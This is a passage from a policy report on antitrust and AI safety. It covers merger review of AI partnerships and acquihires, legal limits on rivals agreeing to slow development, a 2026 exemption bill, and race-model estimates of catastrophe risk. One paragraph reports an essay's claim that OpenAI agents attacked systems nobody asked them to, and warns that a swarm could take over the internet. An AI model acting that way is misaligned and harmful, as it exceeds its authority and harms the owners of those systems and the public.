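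Two Republican FTC commissioners, Melissa Holyoak and Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the agency, supported most of the report but told readers to skip the part about future harm or read it "with tremendous skepticism." They objected that a quick study of three partnerships couldn't support predictions. That's a fair criticism of the predictions, but it doesn't apply to the contract terms, which the FTC had obtained from the companies.

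A stake can weaken competition even if it brings no control. Economists Daniel O'Brien and Steven Salop showed in 2000 how to add such stakes to the index. The increase is the product of the two companies' market shares and the fraction that one owns of the other. With the computing-power shares above, Google's 13.7% of Anthropic adds about 70 points, while a full merger of Anthropic and Google DeepMind would add about 1,000. Seventy is below the American threshold of 100, so by this measure the stake matters little. But the calculation assumes that Google has no influence over Anthropic, and it ignores Anthropic's large spending commitments to Google.

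The EU's April draft took such stakes into account when a merging company owned part of a competitor, but a stake below 5% wouldn't count as a separate concern unless it came with extra rights. The concern was that part-owners compete less hard, which is an advantage in the race models. If an authority made Google sell its stake, Anthropic would be more independent and Google would have more reason to beat it.

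Shared directors are easier to deal with. Section 8 of the Clayton Act forbids one person from serving as a director or officer of two large competitors. It's less clear whether the ban covers an observer who attends board meetings without a vote. Microsoft had an observer seat on OpenAI's board and gave it up in July 2024, when regulators were already examining the partnership.

#### Licences paired with mass hiring

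A buyer can also license a company's technology and hire the people who made it. The old company survives on paper.

| Buyer | Company | Reported payment | Who moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Inflection | $650 million | Two founders and most of the staff |
| Amazon | Adept | Not announced | The founders and about 66% of employees |
| Google | Character.AI | $2.7 billion | The founders and part of the research team |
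| Google | Windsurf | $2.4 billion | Two founders and part of the research team |
| Nvidia | Groq | $17 billion or $20 billion | The founder and several executives |
| Nvidia | Poolside | $6 billion | 109 staff |

Microsoft's payment included $30 million for Inflection's promise not to sue over the hiring, according to American Action Forum's *FTC Eyes Reverse Acquihires in AI Sector*. Inflection used the money to pay off its investors. Microsoft already had the staff and the models, so it's hard to say what buying the company would have added.

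Mintz's *AI Acquihires Under Fire* (2026) reports that the American duty to notify applies to purchases of "assets or stock," and that Ferguson has asked when hiring a team amounts to buying an asset. In January 2026 he said the FTC was starting to examine whether companies use hiring deals to get around merger review, according to Reuters' *US FTC to scrutinize Big Tech's talent acquisition deals, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Senators Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026) urged both agencies to review these deals like any other acquisition.

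The Justice Department is already investigating Nvidia's deal with Groq, a designer of AI chips. It opened the inquiry soon after the companies announced the deal in December 2025, and later sent Nvidia a formal request for information. Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) gives the price as $17 billion, while *Warren, Blumenthal Question Whether NVIDIA’s $20 Billion Groq Deal* (2026), from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, gives it as $20 billion.

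The case will be difficult because Nvidia's licence is non-exclusive, Groq still exists, and engineers are allowed to change jobs. But Groq lost its founder and senior engineers and has been raising $650 million to rebuild, according to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*. The article describes fines as possible and a reversal of the deal as unlikely. The maximum fine for failing to notify regulators is $54,540 a day, or about $20 million a year, roughly 0.1% of what Nvidia paid.

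A clearer rule would help more than a larger fine. Congress could require notification whenever a large AI or chip company licenses a smaller one's technology and hires, for example, a quarter of its research staff within a year. That rule would have covered Amazon's deal with Adept. It would not cover ordinary recruitment, so researchers could still change jobs, including to leave a developer they think is reckless.

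### What the British and European authorities decided

The CMA reviewed five AI arrangements in 2024 and early 2025 and blocked none of them. In four cases it didn't get as far as assessing harm. It found that Microsoft's small investment in the French developer Mistral didn't give Microsoft material influence over the company, and that Google had no material influence over Anthropic. Anthropic's British business was too small for the CMA to review Amazon's investment. Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019 but had not gained control since, so there was no new merger to examine.

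The CMA would probably answer differently about a new investment in Anthropic today than it did about Amazon's. It can generally review a deal if the target has British revenue above £100 million, and Anthropic would reach that if only about 0.2% of its reported annual revenue came from Britain.

The fifth case was Microsoft and Inflection. The CMA decided that a team and its know-how can be a business, so hiring the team and licensing its technology was a merger. It then cleared the deal because Inflection had been a weak competitor. The European Commission also considered the arrangement a merger, but Inflection's revenue was below the EU threshold. The Commission dropped the case in September 2024, after a court ruled that member states could refer deals below the threshold only if they had the power to review those deals themselves.

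The Next Web suggests that European law may have a gap because neither a licence nor a round of hiring is a merger by itself. This is less worrying after the Inflection decisions, since officials can treat the two together as a merger. The harder problem is that the most promising start-ups often have too little revenue to come under review.

### AI in the Google search case

The Google search case was about monopoly rather than mergers, but it could have broken up an AI partnership. Federal judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally protected its dominance in search. That November, the Justice Department asked him to make Google sell its AI investments, including its stake in Anthropic. In March 2025, the department dropped this request and instead asked for advance notice of Google's future AI investments.

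In his September 2025 remedies ruling, Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI chatbots had started to compete with search. But he barred Google from exclusive distribution deals, including for its Gemini app, and ordered it to share some of its search data with qualified competitors. These orders were meant to stop Google from using its search monopoly to win the next market. They also make it easier for other AI developers to catch up, and nobody in the case had to consider how that would affect safety.

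### Whether an authority may weigh safety

Suppose D and E both sell coding agents, and each has made its agent more reliable to win customers from the other. If a merger between them would end that pressure, officials can already object, because a fall in quality is a recognized harm. The EU's April draft added privacy, sustainability and resilience to the list of things companies compete on. It didn't list safety separately, but a fault that could shut down many customers at once would be relevant to both quality and resilience.

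It's much harder for D and E to use safety as a defence. Suppose they argue that they could test their models for three more months if they weren't racing each other. Under merger law, they would be admitting to a harm, because the safety case for a merger depends on effects that the EU draft counted against mergers. The draft treated the delay or closure of an overlapping research project as a harm to innovation, and Crowell & Moring notes that it also listed delayed product launches among the possible results of coordination between rivals.

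In 1963, the US Supreme Court held in *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank* that a merger which substantially lessens competition is illegal even if it would benefit society in other ways. The American merger guidelines take their 30% market-share threshold from the same case, according to Paul, Weiss' *DOJ and FTC Issue Final 2023 Merger Guidelines*.

D and E would do better to claim a benefit that doesn't come from reduced rivalry, for example that each has safety data the other needs. European officials would ask whether the benefit was verifiable, whether it would reach consumers and whether it required a merger. The need for a merger would be hard to show, since the two might be able to share the data by contract. Another problem is that a disaster would mostly hurt people who aren't D's or E's customers. The Commission's draft offered guidance on benefits outside the affected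 market and on collective benefits, so Europe is probably the better place to try the argument, though nobody has yet tested it with AI safety.

#### Public-interest grounds

In the EU, national governments can act against a merger that raises no competition problem if it threatens a legitimate public interest. Mondaq's *A New Playbook for EU Merger Control* lists public security, media plurality and financial stability, and says that other interests, such as consumer protection, may qualify. The government has to identify the specific risk and choose a proportionate response. It might therefore be able to block a merger that would give a careless company control of a dangerous model. But it can't allow a merger that the European Commission has prohibited.

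British ministers can do both. In 2008 they added financial stability to the legal grounds for intervening in mergers so that they could let Lloyds TSB buy HBOS, a failing bank, even though the competition authority had warned of harm to customers. A future government could add AI safety in the same way. But the precedent isn't encouraging. Ministers approved the deal in a hurry to prevent a disaster and had little time to check whether it would do so. HBOS's losses then nearly caused Lloyds to fail, and the state ended up owning about 43% of the merged bank.

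The Clayton Act has no such exception. Mergers between American banks or telecoms companies may also need approval from those industries' own regulators, and Congress could give an AI regulator a similar power to reject mergers on safety grounds. Congress would have to write an exemption to let a regulator approve a merger that breaks the Clayton Act.

#### Conditions on approval

The agencies can settle a case by allowing a merger with conditions, and companies sometimes accept conditions that a court might not have imposed. In 2025 the FTC challenged the advertising company Omnicom's purchase of its rival Interpublic, claiming the merger would make collusion easier. The final order bars Omnicom from making agreements that steer advertising away from publishers because of their political views, and requires annual compliance reports, according to White & Case.

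If the FTC can attach a condition about publishers' political views to an advertising merger, it could probably obtain promises about model testing in an AI merger. But the same example shows the risk that an agency able to demand whatever it likes in return for approval will ask for safety under one president and political favours under the next. A safety condition is easier to defend if it is tied to a harm alleged in the agency's complaint, such as the loss of a rival that had pushed the merging company to be more reliable.

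Officials reviewing a merger normally ask the companies to sell one of their overlapping businesses to a buyer who will compete with them. That remedy would make the AI race worse. If D and E had to sell E's research programme to a newcomer, there would still be five frontier developers, and the newcomer would be under pressure to prove itself. The safety argument for the merger depends on closing the programme, so an authority that accepted it would have to set unfamiliar conditions: a date for closing the programme, a limit on the computing power used for capability research, and an independent monitor who can inspect the records and the chips.

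### Intervening early or holding back

American policymakers have heard two opposite recommendations about AI and competition law. *Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025), a CSET brief that warns the industry will become less competitive, argues for early action. It argues that the market's structure is starting to harden, and that by the time the harm is obvious, it may be too late to undo.

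His best historical example is the American telephone monopoly, AT&T. A 1956 settlement made it license more than 7,800 patents without charge, and innovation outside telecoms later rose by 15%. The settlement also revealed inventions that AT&T had kept off the market because they threatened its business, including the answering machine. This is evidence that a monopolist can hold back technology, as supporters of a single AI developer hope. But AT&T held back a harmless product like the answering machine to protect its business, and a monopolist would have no similar reason to hold back a profitable model that endangered the public.

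The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argues for restraint. ITIF's *Antitrust and AI*, based on testimony to Congress, points out that newcomers such as OpenAI and Anthropic lead the field and that the big technology companies are investing in AI rather than trying to suppress it. It defends cloud partnerships because they give start-ups patient capital and help them grow. It also argues that existing law is flexible enough to deal with bad conduct when it appears.

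ITIF's account has so far held up well for model developers, where five American companies are still at the frontier. Corrigan's has done better on computing power, since five companies own most of the world's total and their share has been rising. A competition authority could reasonably be relaxed about concentration among model developers and strict about the deals that tie them to the owners of chips.

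The Trump administration has mostly favored restraint. Its July 2025 AI Action Plan ordered a review of earlier FTC investigations to ensure they didn't "unduly burden AI innovation." But the inquiries into hiring deals show that the agencies haven't abandoned enforcement.

Corrigan and ITIF disagree about which policy will produce more innovation, but both want the United States to stay ahead of China, and neither is trying to slow AI down. Both policies have drawbacks for someone who worries about the race. Early action would keep more developers in the race, which generally increases the danger in race models, while restraint would let the owners of computing power decide which developers stay in.

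### How enforcement goes wrong

The FTC's case against Meta shows the risk of acting late. Meta, then called Facebook, bought Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. The case came to trial in April 2025, and in November the judge ruled that the FTC had failed to prove that Meta held a monopoly. The FTC has appealed. AI develops much faster than such cases proceed. The Justice Department had been looking at the Groq deal for about nine months when the investigation became public, and OpenAI released three GPT-6 models in one month.

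Meta also won because the judge decided that the market included TikTok and YouTube, which the FTC had left out. Both had grown enormously since the purchases, so the delay had made the FTC's definition harder to defend. Officials reviewing an AI merger could make the same mistake by leaving out open-weight models that customers are about to adopt. They could also make the opposite mistake by counting a Chinese developer as a competitor when governments and banks would never buy from it.

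Merger conditions don't work unless regulators enforce them. In 2010 the Justice Department let Ticketmaster merge with the concert promoter Live Nation on condition that the new company didn't retaliate against venues that used other ticket sellers. In 2019 the department concluded that the company had repeatedly retaliated, and responded by extending the conditions. In 2024 it sued to break the company up. Concertgoers could live with a decade of weak enforcement, but regulators might get only one chance to enforce a limit on the speed of AI research.

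The penalty would have to be large as well as quick. If breaking the limit was worth $2 billion to the merged company and the monitor caught half of all breaches, a fine below $4 billion would leave the company better off cheating. An authority could instead require the company to get the monitor's approval before each large training run, so that a breach would be visible before the model existed.

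## Letting rivals agree on safety without forming a cartel

If developers D and E agree to hold back a dangerous model for three months, they may break competition law, even though a single chief executive could order the same delay without breaking it if the two companies merged. A government that keeps developers separate therefore has to decide which kinds of cooperation to allow.

The main American rule is section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints, because a literal reading would ban almost every contract. The Justice Department can prosecute the worst offences as crimes, with fines of up to $100 million for a company and up to ten years in prison for an individual. Customers can also sue for three times what they lost.

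A developer may fear the lawsuits more than the prosecutors. Suppose D and E have 20 million subscribers between them, and a court decides that their three-month delay reduced the value of each subscription by $2 a month. The loss is $120 million, which is tripled, so D and E owe $360 million. The subscribers can collect all of it from either company.

Section 1 covers only agreements. If D postpones a model and E then decides independently to do the same, neither has broken it. A developer can also promise the public that it will slow down, as long as it hasn't arranged this with a rival.

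### Why safety is a weak defence

Some agreements are illegal per se, which means courts don't ask what the companies intended or whether the agreement hurt anyone. Fixing prices, rigging bids, dividing up customers and agreeing to produce less usually fall into this group. Courts judge most other agreements case by case, under the rule of reason. They weigh the harm to competition against the benefits, and ask whether a milder agreement would have achieved the same benefits. Defendants usually win these cases, so D and E would much prefer this kind of review.

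But it wouldn't help them much if safety was their only justification. The leading case is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to bid against one another on price. The society argued that price competition would lead engineers to cut corners and produce dangerous buildings and bridges, which is close to the argument about companies A and B. Without considering whether the society was right, the Supreme Court held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition and that anyone who wants an exception for their industry has to persuade Congress. Nobody can therefore defend a restraint in court by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

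Under the ruling, agreements that help a market work better can still be legal. D and E could argue that a shared test lets customers compare their coding agents, so the two compete harder on reliability. That argument is much harder to make for an agreement to prevent a disaster that would mostly hurt people who buy nothing from either company. American law is therefore more likely to allow safety agreements about faults that customers would punish anyway than agreements about the shared hazard.

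### Sorting agreements by legal risk

| Agreement | Legal risk today | What would raise the risk | Effect on the race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing threat information | Low | Discussing prices, customers or release plans | Little |
| Joint safety research | Low | Promising not to do the same research alone | Little |
| Common test standards | Low to moderate | Writing a test that shuts out a rival | Little, unless the tests are long and binding |
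| Delaying releases | High, possibly illegal per se | Leaving the end date open | Slows sales, but not necessarily research |
| Capping capability research | High, with few precedents | Including limits on sales or prices | Slows the race directly |

The agreements that would do most to slow the race carry the most legal risk, but companies hesitate even over the lower-risk ones at the top of the table. They all face the threat of distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, and they could spot it sooner by pooling details of suspicious accounts. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* cites testimony from Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body. He said antitrust concerns had made its members cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and had kept them from discussing how to counter it.

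People who helped develop a bill to exempt such cooperation wrote the article, so they have a reason to stress the legal obstacle. But they acknowledge that commercial pressure and personal rivalries also keep the companies apart. A company that doesn't want to help its rivals may use antitrust law as an excuse.

Joint research has a bad history in the car industry. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers, alleging that they had used a joint research programme to avoid competing on exhaust pollution controls. The carmakers settled without admitting the allegation. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean exhaust gases better than the law required. In both cases the authorities objected to companies slowing the development of technology that protects third parties. An AI agreement should therefore limit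 only capability research, and leave every developer free to do more safety work than the others.

Companies can also use safety standards to shut out competitors. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit, the piping that protects electrical wires, recruited people to join a fire-safety association and vote against plastic conduit. They said plastic was a fire hazard, but it also threatened their sales. The Supreme Court refused to give them immunity from antitrust liability. Developers of closed AI models could similarly push for a safety test that no open-weight model can pass.

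Just Security warns that a joint limit on releases could look like an agreement to restrict output, which could make it illegal per se. It is harder to predict how courts would treat a cap on research. They condemn a type of agreement automatically only after long experience with it, and the American carmakers' settlement left no ruling to follow. Courts might therefore review a cap case by case, but the engineers' case would still count against its safety justification.

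A release delay is also a poor substitute for a research cap, because if D and E keep a model off the market for three months, they can still use it internally to build the next one.

### The dispute of 2026

In late 2024 the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their general guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors, leaving companies with less official advice. In February 2026 the agencies asked for public comments on a replacement. The Mercatus Center, a research group at George Mason University, called the inquiry "timely and welcome."

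#### The exemption bill

On 23 July, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a bill to exempt some AI cooperation from antitrust law. Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides led it in the House. Sen. Jim Banks's office (2026) presented the bill mainly as a defence against China and quoted Banks calling the AI race one "America can't afford to lose."

The text reaches much further than that. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) lists six kinds of risk:

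- theft, distillation or weaponization of AI by a hostile country
- help with chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber weapons
- serious damage to critical infrastructure
- loss of human ability to oversee or shut down an AI system
- AI that improves itself in ways that create one of these dangers
- weak protection against unauthorized access.

The bill would let companies share information and assistance to reduce these risks, and agree to delay or limit the release, development or training of AI. It therefore covers the two riskiest rows in the table. Before starting a joint delay, companies would have to send the Justice Department a written notice describing the risk and the restriction.

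If sued, the companies would have to prove they acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing a listed risk. The bill defines "exclusive purpose" to mean that at most an insubstantial part of what they did had another aim. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop even a well-intentioned plan if it was likely to increase the listed risks overall.

These are real safeguards, but the bill requires no approval for a delay, no waiting period after notice and no end date. It also keeps the notices secret from the public. Sen. Adam Schiff's office, in its *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), lists price fixing, market allocation, boycotts and monopolization as still illegal, but the clause in the bill that names these practices limits only information sharing. In joint delays, a court would have to rule out these practices through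 the exclusive-purpose test.

An earlier version gave officials more power. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which Latta offered in June, required notice to the FTC as well. It also withdrew the exemption if either agency determined that the companies were acting in bad faith or unreasonably harming competition. Under the July bill, the Attorney General has to convince a judge, which protects companies from an administration that wants to punish them but makes it slower to stop a harmful agreement.

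Senators also tried to add an exemption to the annual defence policy bill, which Congress treats as legislation it has to pass. According to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026), they had secured a narrow version earlier in the year, but it had not become law when the argument became public in September.

#### Amodei's request and the lawsuit

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay published on 12 September by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls for slower AI progress. He says he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could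 take over the internet.

Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic promised to do this on its own. Developers in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Section 1 doesn't affect Anthropic's promise, because no rival is party to it. The second step is the difficult one, and Amodei acknowledges it would need government support.

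ABC News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) quotes him asking the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." OpenAI's Sam Altman welcomed the idea of consistent federal safety requirements but replied that "we do not believe we need to wait for an anti-trust exemption" or new laws to begin. Both have a point, since developers can already exchange test methods, let in evaluators and ask Congress for common rules, but would take a serious legal risk if they agreed to limit how fast they develop AI.

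Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also responded favourably that day. On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued all four companies in a federal court in California, seeking to represent subscribers nationwide. They argue that the companies agreed to slow down, largely through these public statements, and that the slowdown would make subscriptions less valuable.

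Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation, which is sensible because American law generally protects joint lobbying. The case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, was still at the complaint stage on 3 October, and the court had not certified a class (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*).

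The suit looks weak if it rests only on the public statements. Four executives can endorse the same idea without committing their companies to anything, and Altman's reply was partly a request for regulation. The subscribers would also have to show that a slowdown harmed them. But if a judge lets the case proceed, the subscribers can demand the companies' private messages, which might contain stronger evidence. Even a failed suit gives company lawyers another reason to forbid such conversations.

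#### The government's response

Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the Trump administration called the companies' request "moat-digging," business slang for keeping competitors out. It says the companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. That is far more than a waiver to let the companies talk to each other, so the two sides may not have been arguing about the same proposal.

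On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, the Accord has four layers: each company will monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that these controls work, hire an independent auditor, and appoint a board committee to oversee the results. The Accord is voluntary and sets no penalties, though its text suggests that some of it might later become law.

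The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards, and the law firm Crowell & Moring has pointed out that this may raise antitrust concerns. The president's signature doesn't remove those concerns. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies defended a scheme to prop up petrol prices by claiming that federal officials had approved of it. The Supreme Court held that such approval was no defence without authority from Congress. The signatories are probably safe while they discuss audits and tests, but they would be much less safe if they discussed when each planned to release its next model.

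The argument continued into November, when Amodei published a second essay and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a group of antitrust experts about an exemption.

### What the Accord leaves out

Because the Accord sets no speed limit, developers in Gan's model gain as much as before from hurrying, and the race doesn't slow. The Accord could still lower the risk by increasing safety work. If it led all three developers to spend 10% of their computing power on safety instead of 5%, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 67.5%. If they spent 25%, it would still be 53.6%, because they would respond by racing faster. Without that response, it would be about 46% under Gan's formulas.

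One developer could also slow down on its own, but its rivals would slow down by less. The table compares this with a rule that binds all three developers, under strict and milder limits.

| Limit on capability research | Rivals' research if only one developer keeps to the limit | Risk if only one keeps to it | Risk if all three keep to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% of computing power | 35% | 57% | 6% |
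| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

At every level in the table, a limit adopted by one developer achieves 27% to 30% of what it would if every developer adopted it. In this model, persuading every developer to accept the mildest limit achieves more than persuading one to almost stop its capability research.

A promise by all three wouldn't be stable either. At the slow common speed, another month of delay would reduce the hazard far too little to be worth it to a developer acting alone. Each would want to speed up again, and could do so secretly if nobody was checking. An antitrust exemption would let developers make an agreement without forcing them to keep it, though it might help indirectly. Courts generally refuse to enforce illegal contracts, but if the agreement were lawful, D could sue E for breaking it.

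Gan's model also suggests how to distinguish a speed limit from an ordinary cartel. A cartel raises prices by selling less. If developers capped capability research, they could use the freed computing power to serve customers and sell more of their existing models, although better ones would arrive later. Gan's model contains no prices, so he doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless. But officials could watch for developers that cap research and also raise prices or ration access, which would make the agreement look much more like a cartel.

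### Choosing a legal tool

| Tool | Protection from federal officials | Protection from customers' lawsuits | Use for a joint delay or research cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency guidance | In practice, until officials change it | None | Poor |
| Business review letter | In practice, for the plan described | None | Poor |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Guarantees case-by-case review | Limits damages to the actual loss | Very limited |
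| Exemption like the Banks-Schiff bill | Yes, if the companies prove their purpose | Yes, on the same condition | Good |
| Government-supervised agreement | Yes, while members follow the approved plan | Yes, on the same condition | Possible, but untested |

Guidance is the quickest option to produce. In April 2014 the agencies said that antitrust law shouldn't prevent companies from sharing information about cyber threats. Some companies remained nervous, and Congress passed an exemption 20 months later, in December 2015. An article in Just Security raises the concern that there won't be that much time with AI. Even the perception that enforcers might act can deter companies from cooperating, according to an article in Lawfare.

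A business review letter is the Justice Department's answer to a company that asks whether officials would challenge a particular plan. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. Both often take months, according to Just Security, but in 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, the two agencies promised to answer urgent requests within seven days of receiving the necessary information. They could make the same promise for requests about AI safety. A favourable letter still wouldn't prevent subscribers from suing.

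The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives joint research ventures case-by-case review. If the members notify the agencies, it also limits damages to the actual loss, so D and E in the earlier example would owe $120 million instead of $360 million. This helps a shared safety laboratory but does little for a research cap, because the law generally doesn't cover limits on the research that members do outside the venture. Just Security points out that the law also suits formal ventures better than two engineers who need to compare notes about a new attack.

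An exemption like the one in the Banks-Schiff bill would protect companies from both officials and private plaintiffs, but companies couldn't be sure it applied until a court said so. Suppose D's lawyers think there is a 10% chance that a judge will reject the company's account of its purpose. With $360 million at stake, the expected cost is $36 million before legal fees. That's small for a frontier developer, but it could deter a start-up. Approval in advance would give companies more certainty.

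Companies could get that approval through a government-supervised agreement. The Defense Production Act lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and gives members a defence against antitrust claims. The Attorney General must first find that a less anticompetitive agreement could not achieve the same purpose, and officials take part in the meetings. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment. Congress intended the law mainly to support production, so using it to slow an industry would probably bring a legal challenge. Still, it is the closest thing in existing law to the waiver Amodei requested.

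The government could also avoid the problem by imposing the limit itself. If a law required every developer to wait 90 days before release, D and E would each obey it separately, with no agreement for a court to examine. Just Security reports that a recent executive order created a voluntary 30-day government review of new frontier models, and that officials had considered 90 days. A developer that volunteered for the longer period would lose 60 days to its rivals. A binding rule would remove that disadvantage without the companies having to discuss their plans with each other.

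American exemptions don't apply abroad. A research cap agreed in California would delay products in Europe too, where the law also restricts agreements between competitors. European law can permit an agreement that brings technical or economic progress, but the companies have to show that consumers get a fair share of the benefit. Britain has gone further for climate agreements, where its competition authority has been willing since 2023 to count benefits to all British consumers, including those who don't buy the product. Extending this approach to AI would let officials consider people who don't buy the companies' products but would be hurt by a disaster.

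### The case against an exemption

Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request "a ruse." A safety agreement could be one, because rivals may want to cut spending together even if it makes nobody safer. Suppose D and E each spend $4 billion a quarter on research, mostly to keep up with each other. If both halve this spending, each saves $2 billion a quarter without losing customers to the other.

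A badly designed cap could also protect the leaders. If every developer could expand its research computing by at most 10% a year, one with a million chips could add 100,000, while one with 50,000 could add only 5,000. The leaders would keep their positions while appearing to make the same sacrifice as everyone else, and the administration's "moat-digging" complaint would be fair.

Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, though many wanted official guidance. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought a standard-setting body could work within existing law. A third argued that developers had already shown they don't have the right incentives, so the government should regulate them directly. At least one was open to an exemption, fearing that explicit coordination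 without clear rules would be a slippery slope. The Chamber represents businesses and published the answers without names, so they are better evidence of the range of expert opinion than of how common each view is.

Supporters of the bill reply that the notice, the burden of proof and the Justice Department's power to go to court would make abuse very unlikely. They also point out that guidance doesn't bind private plaintiffs or state authorities. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, likewise sees benefits in joint testing, shared information and pooled resources, and looks for ways to permit them without giving up the core principles of competition law.

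The critics are persuasive about cooperation that is already fairly safe legally. Timely guidance and faster letters would encourage most threat sharing, joint research and testing, without creating a new exception for companies to exploit. Their position is much weaker on delays and research caps. One of the Chamber's experts opposes weighing safety against competition, partly because the engineers' case may forbid it, and recommends guidance instead. But if the case does forbid it, agency guidance can't change that. Only Congress can, by passing an exemption or authorizing a regulator to set the limit.

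A binding rule from a regulator would be better for a research cap, since it would cover every domestic developer and wouldn't depend on rivals' goodwill. If Congress won't pass one, a narrow exemption for delays is worth having, but the Banks-Schiff bill needs three changes: approval by an official before a delay begins, an automatic end date, and publication of each agreement with sensitive details removed. Urgent cases would need a deadline of perhaps a week, or approval could come too late.

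### A checklist for a narrow agreement

Developers could use this checklist under existing law when they share threat information, do safety research together or use common tests. A joint delay or research cap should meet the same conditions, but would also need an exemption or government supervision.

1. Name a specific hazard, the evidence for it and the people it threatens. "AI safety" is too vague.
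2. Explain why each developer can't deal with the hazard alone.
3. Choose the mildest measure that would work. If a shared warning is enough, don't delay a release.
4. Keep prices, customers, sales forecasts and hiring out of the discussion. Have an antitrust lawyer attend, and keep minutes.
5. Send sensitive information to an independent body that passes on only what members need. It could warn them about a new way to bypass safeguards without naming the model or its release date.
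6. Offer the same terms to newcomers and to developers of open-weight models, and don't organize a boycott of those who refuse to join.
7. Leave every member free to test for longer, do more safety research and publish safety findings.
8. Set an end date, such as 90 days, and require new evidence for any extension.
9. Tell the competition authorities in each major market before starting, and publish a summary.
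10. Have independent evaluators check compliance, and leave penalties to a court or regulator. Rivals that punish one another for moving too fast are behaving like a cartel, whatever their motives.

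## Setting the rules on patents, copyright, trade secrets and copying

A government can also leave developers separate and change what the winner of the race gets to keep. Stronger exclusive rights over AI methods affect safety in two opposite ways.

Suppose company A is six months ahead of company B and needs three months to test its model. If the law stops B from copying A's methods, B needs the full six months to catch up, so A can finish testing and still launch three months before B. If B can copy freely and catch up in two months, A loses its lead by testing. Exclusive rights therefore make it easier for A to test before launch. But both companies knew the rules before either was ahead. Exclusive rights make the lead more valuable, because the leader can expect six months alone on the market instead of two, so both companies have more reason to cut corners to get ahead.

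Whether strong rights do more good than harm depends on how long leads last. If the weekly leapfrogging that Baasch welcomed is typical of the industry, few developers hold a lead long enough to use it for testing, and strong rights do more harm by enlarging the prize than good by protecting the lead. The case for strong rights would improve if one careful developer pulled well ahead.

### How much a smaller prize could achieve

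In Gan's model, if the contest between three developers is half as decisive, so that a year's head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 1.6 instead of 2.5, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 49%. If the prize's share of the industry's value is cut from 50% to 25% instead, the chance falls to 48.7%. These are the same result, because the contest part of his hurdle depends on decisiveness (κ) multiplied by the prize's share (π), and each change halves that product.

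His other runs show what smaller changes would do.

| Strength of the contest (κ × π) | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Half the baseline | 8% | 49% |
| 19% below the baseline | 25% | 66% |
| Baseline | 50% | 75% |
| 9% above the baseline | 75% | 79% |
| 50% above the baseline | 95% | 81% |

Gan doesn't connect any of these cases to intellectual property, so reading them as effects of weaker or stronger rights is an inference. If the inference is right, weakening rights would help more than strengthening them would hurt, since racing developers are already going almost as fast as they can.

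The legal change would have to be large, though. To bring the prize's share down to 25%, the prize would have to shrink from three times the value of a developer's ordinary business to equal that value. Copying could also reduce the value of the ordinary business. If it halved the value of both, the prize's share would still be 50% and developers would race as hard as before. They might also take less care, as the older rating agencies seem to have done when competition from Fitch reduced their expected profits.

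### What each right covers

| Right | What it can cover in AI | How a rival can get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Patent | A new training method, chip design or product feature | Use a different method |
| Copyright | Program code, and the books, articles and images in training data | Write new code, or use other data |
| Trade secret | Trained parameters (weights), training recipes, choice of data | Work it out independently |
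| Terms of use | What customers do with a model's answers | Get the answers from someone who never accepted the terms |
| Non-compete clause | Where staff may work next, and how soon | Wait, or hire where courts won't enforce the clause |

#### Patents

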